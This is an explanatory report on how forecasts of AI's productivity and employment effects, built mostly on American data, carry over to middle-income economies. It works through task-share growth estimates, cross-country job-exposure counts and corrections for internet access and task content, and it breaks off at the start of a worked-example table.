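# How forecasts of AI's economic effects transfer to middle-income economies

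## How the forecasts for rich economies are made

Economists at universities, central banks and international lenders forecast how much AI will change a country's productivity, output and employment, usually over about ten years. Most of them work with American data. According to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), most studies cover the United States and other advanced economies, and few economists have estimated AI's effect on productivity in poorer countries.

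A finance ministry in Brasília or Manila that wants a forecast of AI's economic effects therefore usually uses one made for a rich economy. Whether that forecast is any good depends on its inputs, which are few enough to go through one at a time.

### Which countries count as middle-income

Each July the World Bank sorts economies by gross national income per person, in dollars, adjusted to smooth out short-term swings in exchange rates. Middle-income economies are those in its lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income bands. In Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), the lower band for the year to June 2027 runs from $1,176 to $4,635 and the upper band from $4,636 to $14,375. Income per person at the top of the combined range is about twelve times that at the bottom.

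ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), an American accrediting body's copy of the World Bank list, classifies Brazil, China, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand as upper-middle-income and India as lower-middle-income. The Philippines, Viet Nam, Jordan, Micronesia and Sri Lanka moved from the lower band to the upper one on July 1, 2026, so studies that use the previous year's list count them as lower-middle-income. A country can move up without its people earning more. Jordan moved up largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought, as the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains.

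"Emerging market" is a looser label than "middle-income" and can include high-income countries. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, charts 21 emerging markets on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The World Bank classes seven of the 21 as high-income: Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Poland, Chile and Saudi Arabia. Those seven take seven of the top nine places, so an average over the whole group makes countries such as Indonesia and Peru look better prepared than they are.

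The IMF and the World Bank also use the category "emerging market and developing economies" (EMDEs), which includes low-income countries and a few high-income ones, such as Chile, as well as middle-income countries. EMDE figures therefore don't describe middle-income economies alone, though figures for the two groups often support the same general conclusion.

### From jobs to tasks

Economists long modeled technology's effect on work with a production function, an equation that gives a country's output from its capital and labor. In the classic version, Y = AK^α L^(1−α), Y is output, A is the state of technology, K is capital and L is labor. The exponents fix labor's share of national income at 1−α however much A rises, so in this model better technology can never shift income share from workers to owners of machines. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out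 that labor's share has fallen across advanced economies since the 1980s, which the equation cannot explain.

The newer approach breaks each occupation into tasks. A customer-support agent reads a complaint, looks up the company's policy, writes a reply, calms an angry caller and logs the case. Software might take over the lookup and the logging and draft the reply for the agent to correct, but not help calm the caller. The effect on the number of agents then depends on several factors combined.

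Displacement occurs when a machine does what a person did, so the firm needs fewer people for that work. The productivity effect increases demand for workers. When customer support gets cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and people are needed for the tasks that remain. If buyers respond strongly to lower prices, employment can rise even as each agent handles more cases. Technology also creates new tasks, such as checking the software's answers.

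Wages can also rise or fall even where AI helps workers without replacing any of them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that when AI takes over the easy part of a job, the expert who does the rest becomes more valuable, but when it lets anyone do the expert part, more people can do the job and pay may fall.

Forecasts treat these forces very unequally because economists can list only the tasks that exist today. They ask which of those tasks AI could do or speed up, and the resulting share is called exposure. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations, so counts of threatened jobs come with no matching count of jobs created. Exposure is also only a judgment of technical feasibility, and whether an employer acts on it depends on cost, law and habit.

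### The task-share calculation

The most widely cited cautious estimate of AI's effect on growth uses the same task framework. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. The intuition is simple. Suppose a task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by a tenth. The economy can then make what it made before with about 0.2 percent fewer resources. Adding this up over every task that AI affects gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined:

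TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu bases his estimates for the United States on other researchers' measurements. Tasks that AI could do or speed up make up about 20 percent of the economy by value. Employers will find AI worth paying for within ten years for about 23 percent of these tasks, a proportion that comes from research on computer vision. Multiplying the two percentages gives an affected share of about 4.6 percent of the economy.

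Acemoglu averages two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, and gets a 27 percent saving in labor costs. Labor is only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, which also use equipment, software and buildings, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4 percent.

The gain over the whole decade is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent. That is about 0.07 percentage point a year, which is how the World Bank and Gambacorta and colleagues quote it. Comparing the 0.66 percent with another forecaster's annual figure would overstate this gain by a factor of ten.

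Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and easy to score, and AI should save less on work where success depends on context and results are hard to check quickly. Allowing for that lowers the ten-year gain to about 0.53 percent.

The forecast may also be too low. Its exposure figure rests on 2023 judgments of what language models could do, which are now out of date. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. The formula also omits new products and faster scientific research. Of the two inputs, the affected share is more likely to need revising upward.

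### Why other estimates come out higher

Gambacorta and colleagues compare Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year with three 2024 estimates of between 0.3 and 0.9. Two are for the United States, one by Aghion and Bunel and the other by Filippucci and colleagues, and the third, by Bergeaud, is for the euro area. Gambacorta and colleagues say these estimates are higher partly because they use higher estimates of each industry's exposure to AI.

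The World Bank finds that studies put the share of American tasks that AI will make more productive, after allowing for both exposure and adoption, at 5 to 15 percent. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range. Raising the share to 15 percent in the formula and keeping the 14.4 percent saving gives a gain of 2.2 percent over the decade, or about 0.2 point a year. With the share at 15 percent, the saving would have to rise to about 20 percent to reach 0.3 point a year, and to about 60 percent to reach 0.9.

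Gambacorta and colleagues report that experiments on single tasks have found gains of 10 to 65 percent in workers' output, and the saving in the formula has to cover capital costs too. The highest estimates therefore hold only if AI spreads widely and saves a great deal wherever it is used, or if the affected share is larger than the World Bank's range allows.

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and affects them more strongly. It also models how adoption rises over time, based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. It forecasts a gain of about 1.5 percent by 2035, a bit more than twice Acemoglu's.

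Briggs and Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, are at the optimistic end of the range, with a 2023 estimate that the World Bank puts at about 1 point a year. They assume that AI keeps improving, that adoption is broad and that most workers benefit. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek go further and assume that AI speeds up innovation, which changes both the size and the kind of forecast. Most of the American studies describe a one-time rise in the level of productivity over about a decade, after which growth returns to normal. Growth could stay higher if AI speeds up research.

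Past technologies offer a rough check on these forecasts. The World Bank cites estimates that electrification may eventually have added about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe, after factory owners spent decades redesigning their buildings around it, and that information technology added about 0.5. A forecast of 0.07 for AI is small by comparison, while a forecast of 0.9 implies an effect as large as electrification's that arrives sooner.

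### What has happened so far in rich economies

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a sample of 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure and divide them into five groups.

The study finds no widespread displacement across workers of all ages. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace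 with their employment in less exposed ones. This is the study's main result. The same gap was 15 percent in data to July 2025.

Several details fit an AI explanation. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it for help. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The divergence kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which counts against expensive credit as the cause.

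Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list details that fit less well with AI as the cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which leans toward big firms, than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. The divergence looks solid, but how much of it is due to AI is still unclear.

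Findings from other rich countries are mixed. In Britain, researchers have reported similar falls in hiring of exposed young workers, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In Denmark, by contrast, studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed put the economic effects at less than 1 percent. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explains the drop in hiring of young Canadians, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. According to the French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), nobody can yet determine the total effect in France, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

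Measured productivity gains tend to be smaller in studies whose conditions are closer to those of the whole economy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments inside firms, and generally less in studies that compared workers before and after an ordinary AI rollout. Over 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

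Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French companies with 20 or more employees for the Banque de France early in 2026. Two-thirds were using generative AI, and 31 percent of those, or about one in five French firms of that size, said they had already seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to further use was a lack of use cases, which 38 percent of firms named. Firms used AI mainly in support functions. Over the next three years, they expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.

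Adoption figures like these are hard to compare even between rich countries. The World Bank reports that less than one-fifth of American firms use AI. The French figure is about three times as high, and managers' enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from the questions and the sampling, since the French survey leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees and counts experimental use.

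AI has had little visible effect on aggregate productivity so far. Global productivity growth slowed from about 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s to 1.1 percent in the 2010s, and the World Bank expects about 0.8 percent this decade unless a major technology changes the trend. An extra 0.07 percentage points a year would be hard to detect at that rate, while an extra 0.9 would more than double it.

### Four assumptions that travel with a forecast

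An economist who applies an American forecast to Mexico uses the American value for every input. The World Bank does this in its global scenarios, adding the same 0.6 or 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in rich and poor countries. It calls the assumption "especially optimistic" for emerging market and developing economies. Applying a forecast this way involves four separate assumptions, any one of which could be wrong on its own.

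The economist assumes that people in both countries do the same tasks. The affected share of GDP depends on what workers do all day, and a language model can help with less of the work in a country with many farmers and few accountants. Gambacorta and colleagues rank agriculture, transport and construction as the least exposed industries and finance, education and information as the most exposed, and agriculture is a notably larger share of output in emerging markets. Counts of exposed jobs in 135 countries test this assumption directly. A longer-run version of the assumption is that poorer countries will in time develop the American mix of work. Premature deindustrialization in Latin America and Asia, where manufacturing peaked earlier and at a lower level than in the early industrializers, tests that version.

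For these forecasts to transfer, firms also have to adopt AI at the American pace. Acemoglu's formula sets adoption at 23 percent, so a country that reaches half that rate would get half the gain. Growth forecasts recalculated for emerging economies show how much differences in preparedness change the results. Mobile money and AI chatbots are test cases for the more hopeful possibility that poorer countries can adopt a new technology quickly without first building the one it replaces.

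For a forecast to transfer, the gain per task also has to be the same. The customer-support experiment in Acemoglu's average mostly involved agents in the Philippines, whose productivity rose by 15 percent on average, according to the World Bank. So the gain in output reached at least one middle-income country before anyone had forecast it for the United States. But an hour of work saved is worth less to an employer where wages are low, and the software may cost just as much, so fewer tasks will be worth handing over to AI. Researchers can use robots in China and Southeast Asia to study how automation affects workers where labor costs less, and call centers in the Philippines and India to measure AI's gain per task.

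Finally, the task-share formula leaves out a country's place in world trade because it treats each economy in isolation. The United States buys customer support from the Philippines, among other countries. When an American company uses AI to answer its own calls, the saving counts as a gain in the American forecast, but the lost contract appears only in a forecast for the Philippines, if someone has made one. Trade can also help. Gambacorta and colleagues expect countries that import AI-intensive services to gain from lower prices, and those in the AI supply chain to gain from stronger demand. Automation in one country can affect jobs in another, as American robots have affected workers in Mexico, Colombia and Brazil. Call centers and software firms in the Philippines and India face the same pressure from AI, while exporters in Mexico, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam sell the servers and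 chips that AI runs on.

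## Counting exposed jobs in 135 countries

Acemoglu's forecast assumes that tasks AI could do or speed up make up about a fifth of the economy. That figure is for the United States. The obvious way to check it for Brazil or India is to score each occupation's exposure to AI, look up how many people in each country work in it, and add up the results. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, and the World Bank, did this for 135 countries.

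The estimated share of jobs exposed to AI rises with national income, from about 15 percent in low-income countries to about 32 percent in high-income ones. Separate corrections for workers without internet access and for workers who share a job title but do different work both lower exposure further in poorer countries, though there is much less evidence for the second correction.

### From a task list to an exposure score

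An exposure index starts with a list of what people do in each job. Most researchers use O*NET, a database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation requires. The US Department of Labor built it to help people choose careers. Researchers judge how well AI could handle each entry, then average the judgments for each occupation.

Eloundou and colleagues popularized a method that counts a task as exposed if a language model would halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores implied about 80 percent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, but only 19 percent could see at least half affected. Any count of "exposed jobs" therefore depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses.

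Felten, Raj and Seamans instead scored abilities, matching ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities that each job requires. *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) puts those scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Dancers score 0, operators of weaving machines about 25, bus drivers about 50 and financial managers 100. Bus drivers probably score so high because the index covers many kinds of AI.

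Despite such differences, the indexes mostly rank occupations similarly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares six of them and finds correlations between 0.55 and 0.91.

O*NET describes American jobs. Demombynes and colleagues point out that an occupation probably involves more sophisticated tasks in the United States than in a developing country, so an index built on O*NET will tend to overstate exposure in poorer countries.

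The ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, therefore built an index from a different list, the 29,753 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. According to Murugan and colleagues, the researchers asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a representative sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers used the corrected scores to train a model that scored the remaining tasks. They then averaged the task scores for each of the 436 occupations in the international classification.

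Gmyrek and colleagues use this index, which gives each occupation two numbers, the average score of its tasks and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. In an invented example, an invoice clerk's four tasks score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, for an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05. AI could do a good part of each task. A shop assistant's four tasks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, for an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.40. AI could keep the stock records and answer questions about products, but a person would still have to fill the shelves and serve customers.

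The index sorts exposed occupations into four gradients on this basis. Gradient 1 occupations, such as drivers and sales workers, have low average exposure and widely varying tasks. Gradient 4 occupations, such as clerks and insurance agents, have the highest exposure and the least variation. Gmyrek and colleagues interpret gradients 1 and 2 as leaning toward augmentation, where AI helps the worker, and gradients 3 and 4 as leaning toward automation. Occupations below gradient 1 count as minimally exposed or not exposed.

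Treating a wide spread of scores as a sign of augmentation is an inference with some support. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues, which found in American data that demand for labor falls as the average exposure of a job's tasks rises, but increases as exposure varies more between tasks. Nobody has shown the same for middle-income countries.

All of these scores, like the 2023 judgments behind Acemoglu's forecast, are out of date, so exposure today is probably higher than in any of the counts below, especially in office work.

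### How exposure changes with national income

To turn occupation scores into national figures, Gmyrek and colleagues needed to know how many people hold each job. They had individual survey records for 50 countries. For the other countries they had only broader employment tables, so they used average scores from a "donor" country that was similar in occupational mix, income, internet use, region and population.

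The 135 countries hold 67 percent of the world's workers. The sample covers 99 percent of employment in lower-middle-income countries but only 31 percent in upper-middle-income ones, mainly because China is missing. Malaysia is also missing.

Earlier researchers found different levels of exposure but the same ordering. In the best-known study, from early 2024, IMF economists estimated that AI would affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. The ILO's 2025 estimates, which use the Polish-based index, are much lower.

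| Estimate | High-income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 (% of jobs) | 60 | 40 (all emerging markets) | 40 (all emerging markets) | 26 |
| ILO, 2025 (% of jobs) | 34 | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026 (% of jobs) | 32 | not given | not given | 15 |
| Demombynes and colleagues, 2025 (average score, 0 to 100) | 62 (United States only) | 49 | 44 | 37 |

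The ILO's figures are lower than the IMF's because they use a different index and cut-off, not because AI became less relevant to work between 2024 and 2025. The ratio between country groups is steadier than the level, so it is more useful to an economist adapting an American forecast. In the IMF's estimates, exposure in emerging markets is two-thirds of the rich-country figure. In the ILO's, the ratio is about three-quarters for upper-middle-income countries and three-fifths for lower-middle-income ones.

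Most of the gap comes from differences in the mix of occupations. Murugan and colleagues, who combine the same index with ILO employment data for 141 countries, report that office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. Skilled farm work makes up 0.4 percent of American jobs and 35 percent of Indian ones. The share of white-collar workers alone explains 91 percent of the variation in average exposure between countries.

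People with similar education have similar exposure to AI in almost every country. Gmyrek and colleagues find that about 33 percent of college graduates in low-income countries hold exposed jobs, against about 38 percent in high-income countries. Poorer countries have lower overall exposure largely because fewer of their workers are graduates or have office jobs.

Most of the difference between rich and poor countries is in gradients 3 and 4. Clerks and professionals make up more of the workforce as countries get richer, while every country has drivers and shop workers. Judging by occupations alone, poorer countries seem well placed, because they have only somewhat fewer jobs that AI could help and far fewer that it could take over.

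### Workers without an internet connection

Workers need internet access to use a chatbot, so Gmyrek and colleagues split exposed jobs by whether the worker has it. They could do this for 49 countries, which together have 43 percent of world employment. Surveys in 32 of these countries recorded access directly. For the others, the researchers predicted it from each person's sex, age, education, occupation and industry and from national figures such as income and mobile subscriptions. The predictions were right in 83 percent of the cases they could check against real answers.

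Brazil is among the countries with direct survey answers. The figures for India, Mexico and Thailand come from a model that the researchers fitted to surveys from Latin America, West Africa and a group of mostly rich countries.

Correcting for internet access greatly reduces the share of workers who could use AI in an exposed job in the poorest countries. In Mali, 12 percent of workers hold exposed jobs and a tenth of those workers are online, which leaves about 1.2 percent of the workforce. Across the whole sample, 441.8 million jobs fall in the augmentation gradients, and people without internet access hold 66.9 million of them, or 15.1 percent.

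The 15.1 percent figure understates the problem in developing countries. It includes rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, and the researchers lacked good data for many low-income countries. The surveys also measure internet access at home or in daily life, which is easier to have than a connection at work.

Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, applied a stricter test to Latin America and the Caribbean by estimating which workers use a computer on the job. Between 8 and 12 percent of the region's jobs could gain from augmentation, but nearly half of the workers in those jobs lacked the digital access to benefit.

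Which test is better depends on how people will use AI. A shopkeeper can ask a chatbot for advice on a phone, so home access is a fair measure for that use. A chain store that uses AI to manage its stock needs computers in the store. The share of augmentable jobs that do not benefit from AI in a country like Brazil or Peru could therefore be small or close to half.

Even in poor countries, most people in the jobs most exposed to automation already have internet access. About 13 percent of college graduates in low-income countries hold such jobs, and 72 percent of those graduates are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI before the gains.

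The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the second. A person without a connection can't use a chatbot, so lack of access does delay the gains. But whether an employer replaces a clerk depends on the employer's systems, the price of the software and the clerk's wage. The clerk's home internet is at best a rough indicator that the workplace is digital.

Few jobs are at risk in poorer countries, but those jobs are often among the best available. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households hold exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. Women and young people are more exposed to automation than men and older workers. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10 percent of working women and 6 percent of working men face automation risk.

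In today's rich countries, office work helped women enter paid employment and young people start careers. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could do much of this work before poorer countries create the jobs, which they call a "white-collar bypass." They compare it to premature deindustrialization. This long-run warning is plausible, but exposure scores cannot test it because they cover only existing jobs.

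### The same job title, different work

Using a Polish task list instead of an American one only partly accounts for differences in work between countries, because Poland is a high-income country too. To find out how much the work itself varies, Gmyrek and colleagues used two surveys that ask people what they do on the job. They used data from 31 middle- and high-income countries in PIAAC, which the OECD runs, and from 15 low- and middle-income countries in STEP, a World Bank survey of city dwellers.

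The researchers summarize each occupation in each country by four measures: computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work such as reading and solving problems, and non-routine interpersonal work such as persuading and training people. They then fit one equation to all 46 countries:

exposure = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(non-routine analytical) + f₄(non-routine interpersonal) + error

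Each f is a curve that the researchers estimate from the data. The left side of the equation is the occupation's original score, which is the same in every country, and the right side uses measures that vary by country. They then replace the original score with the one the equation predicts from what workers in each country report doing, and average the predicted scores over that country's workforce.

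An accountant in a country where accountants seldom use computers now gets a lower score than an accountant in Japan. The adjusted national averages follow income per person much more closely than the original ones. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka drop in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. Workers in upper- and lower-middle-income countries report work that is more similar to each other's than to work in rich countries. Analytical work increases from gradient 1 to gradient 3 in rich countries but stays at a lower level throughout in middle-income countries.

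Gmyrek and colleagues don't convert the adjusted scores back into a share of exposed jobs, so there is no corrected version of the 32 and 15 percent figures. They show that the original figures overstate exposure in poorer countries, but not by how much.

A serious weakness of the method is that, for the 15 STEP countries, all four measures in the equation come from workers' answers about computers. Many people in those countries skipped questions (an average of 38 percent skipped those about reading), and most STEP questions allowed only yes or no. The researchers used PIAAC to estimate how each kind of task relates to computer use, then predicted the STEP workers' task scores from their answers about computers. A finding that workers there do less analytical work is therefore close to a finding that they use computers less. However, Caunedo and colleagues, who devised the method, found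 a strong correlation between the predicted scores and scores from the raw STEP answers.

The STEP interviews are also older, dating from 2012 to 2016, while some of the PIAAC ones are from the 2020s. Computer use rose in between, so part of the gap comes from the difference in dates, and the adjustment is probably too large for countries that have digitized quickly. But STEP covers only cities, and the researchers dropped skilled farm workers from both surveys. Work in small towns and villages is likely to be even less digital, so leaving it out tends to make the adjustment too small.

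The direction of the correction is fairly secure, because other researchers have reached the same conclusion by different means. Lewandowski and colleagues used a different exposure index and method and also found large differences in exposure within occupations. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) asked a language model to judge the same tasks separately under each country's conditions. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of the tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

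Shop assistants make up 6.7 percent of employment in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau, a low-income country in West Africa. The original index treats them as equally open to help from AI, but nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, compared with only 4.3 percent of those in Guinea-Bissau. Counting only those with internet access leaves Poland's figure at about 6.7 percent of employment and reduces Guinea-Bissau's to about 0.2 percent.

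To apply the task correction, a researcher would enter each country's survey answers from sales workers into the equation. Sales workers who rarely use a computer would get a low predicted score. Gmyrek and colleagues publish no adjusted score for this occupation, so the size of the drop is unknown. The calculation would also be crude, because it uses broad occupational groups that give shop assistants, cashiers and market traders the same score.

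The task correction would hardly change the count in Guinea-Bissau, because the internet correction has already removed almost all the exposed jobs. It should matter more in a middle-income country such as Thailand or Brazil, where far more shop assistants are online but may use less software at work than shop assistants in Poland.

### The World Bank's headline shares

Most readers will see the figures from the World Bank's 2026 report, which draws on this research. It finds that 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are open to automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could help with another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7 percent in high-income ones, according to the report's announcement (World Bank, 2026) for the latter figure.

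These shares are almost certainly not corrected for internet access or task content. The World Bank's notes describe them as average exposure by occupation and mention neither adjustment. The two high-income shares also add up to 32.9 percent, close to Gmyrek and colleagues' uncorrected 32 percent. The 16.2 percent is therefore the share of jobs that AI could help if every worker had a connection and did the work that the Polish task list describes. The World Bank's description of it as "close to" the rich-country share holds only under those two assumptions.

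Classifying some jobs as augmentable is also doubtful for another reason. The 2024 Latin American study put 14 to 21 percent of jobs in a category called "the big unknown," for occupations that could be either augmented or automated as the technology developed. Many were in shops, hotels and restaurants. The newer index has no such category and counts shop assistants as augmentable, so the World Bank's figure probably includes many jobs that researchers considered unpredictable two years earlier.

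The 4.5 percent figure is misleading for upper-middle-income countries because it averages them with much poorer ones. In the upper-middle-income group, about 10 percent of women and 6 percent of men are at risk, so the overall figure must lie between the two. An official in Mexico or Thailand who quotes 4.5 percent is probably understating the risk.

Putting the ILO's 2025 exposure figures into the task-share calculation would cut an American forecast by about a quarter for an upper-middle-income country and about two-fifths for a lower-middle-income one, before either correction. But the calculation requires exposed tasks' share of GDP, and the ILO reports exposed workers' share of employment. Exposed workers in poorer countries earn far more than the rest. Murugan and colleagues report that white-collar workers hold 14 percent of India's jobs but earn 30 percent of its wages, against 61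 and 74 percent in the United States. India's white-collar share is less than a quarter of the American one by headcount but about two-fifths by pay, so employment shares exaggerate how much smaller AI's effect on output should be in India.

Counts of domestic jobs also leave out money that families receive from relatives abroad. Murugan and colleagues point out that remittances equal about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and that more than 80 percent of this money comes from the United States. Direct exposure in all three countries is below average, but if AI reduced demand for migrants' work in the United States, households in these countries would lose income even with no change in local jobs.

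### Two disagreements about automation

Gambacorta and colleagues say that emerging economies have more clerical workers at risk from AI. That is plausible in absolute numbers, since far more people work in emerging economies than in rich ones. But in the ILO data, clerks and professionals, the workers in gradients 3 and 4, make up a larger share of employment in higher-income countries. A national forecast depends on the share, and the ILO has the stronger evidence on it, with occupational data for 135 countries sorted by income.

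For the *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg and colleagues used a language model to classify 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 countries. They classified each task by whether current technology could take over a meaningful share of the labor under local conditions, and whether it would replace workers, help them or do both. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. Poorer countries have fewer exposed tasks, but in a larger share of them, technology would replace workers without also helping them.

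The World Bank estimates that about 43 percent of exposed jobs in high-income countries are open to automation, compared with about 22 percent in low- and middle-income countries.

Part of the explanation is that the Atlas covers all automation, while the ILO index covers only generative AI. Ordinary software that follows fixed rules accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries, about 40 percent in lower-middle-income countries and about 25 percent in high-income ones. AI plays a substantial part in about 35 percent of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. The difference in coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Garg and colleagues find that in low- and middle-income countries AI also mostly replaces labor in the tasks it affects.

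The two studies also count different things. Suppose software takes over a shop assistant's stock records but nothing else. The Atlas would record a task in which technology replaces labor. The ILO index would record a job that AI could augment, because most of its tasks still need a person. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the shop will need fewer assistants. The Atlas's national shares also give each task the same weight regardless of how many people do it.

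The ILO's count is the better source for the number of jobs at risk from generative AI. The Atlas is more useful as evidence that the same technology does different things in different places. In 11 of 12 countries, its scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did. Adding the Atlas scores to fixed scores and measures of readiness improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries, though this test used European data.

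The Atlas, which counts exposure to ordinary software and machines as well as AI, ranks China first, ahead of the United States. China is an upper-middle-income country, so its rank suggests that exposure is not a simple function of income. The ILO's study has no data for China, so it can neither confirm nor contradict the ranking.

### Does exposure predict who uses AI?

Researchers can check exposure scores against records of actual use. In the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber compare predicted exposure with a sample of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in November 2025. Anthropic had sorted the conversations by O*NET task, and the economists matched the tasks to occupations and countries.

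Occupations with higher predicted exposure generally showed higher use. Managers were the main exception, with high exposure and relatively little use. The economists suggest that managers may worry about confidentiality or lack time to experiment.

Claude is used for a much narrower range of work in middle-income countries than in rich ones. In middle-income countries, tasks typical of information technology workers account for 48 percent of use and teaching tasks for 24 percent. The same two categories make up a little over half of use in high-income countries. An index that counts drivers, shop assistants and clerks as exposed is therefore a poor guide to who in a middle-income country uses Claude today. The data also describe tasks rather than people, so a student's programming homework could count as software work. They cover only Claude, which may appeal to programmers more than other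 chatbots do.

Murugan and colleagues found that, across countries, average exposure alone explains 77 percent of the variation in Claude use per person, 81 percent in countries' ranking by ChatGPT use, and 61 percent in Microsoft's estimates of how many people use generative AI. An increase of 0.10 in a country's average exposure score, a little under half the gap between Burundi and Luxembourg, goes with twelve times as much Claude use per person.

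Those results support exposure indexes much less once the equation includes each country's income per person and share of white-collar workers, because exposure then raises the explained variation by at most 0.001. A finance ministry could predict how much its people will use AI about as well from the national accounts and a labor force survey as from task scores. The indexes are still useful for comparing occupations within a country, as the World Bank's comparison suggests.

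Differences in the work people do also explain only a small part of the differences in AI use. The World Bank finds that exposure is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, while internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries. Most of the gap in use must come from how quickly people and firms take up AI, including in jobs where it could already help them.

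## Growth forecasts recalculated for emerging economies

Middle-income countries have lower AI exposure and adoption than the United States, and these are two of the three numbers that Acemoglu's formula multiplies. Recalculated forecasts put the gain for emerging economies at between about a seventh and about three-quarters of the rich-country gain. The share depends mostly on whether the economist allows for lower adoption and how they measure it.

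### A worked example

Acemoglu used 20 percent exposure, 23 percent adoption and a 14.4 percent cost saving in his estimate for the United States. Rerunning the estimate for a lower-middle-income country requires new values for at least exposure and adoption.

In the OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) estimate that having fewer knowledge-intensive services reduces the gain from AI by roughly 25 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 40 percent in low-income ones. Applying the 25 percent cut to exposure lowers it from 20 to 15 percent. The ILO's job counts would lower it by two-fifths, but Chaar and colleagues use each sector's share of output, which suits the formula better. The true cut is probably somewhat larger than 25 percent, because they use American exposure scores, which overstate exposure in poorer countries.

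The World Bank surveyed AI adoption among firms in the United States and six middle-income countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand). About 24 percent of the American firms used AI for more sophisticated purposes, such as running agents or automating workflows, compared with an average of 10 percent in the other six countries. If that ratio still holds in ten years, the adoption estimate falls from 23 to 9.6 percent. Using this ratio is pessimistic, since the gap is narrower for simpler uses.

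| Inputs | Exposure | Adoption | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
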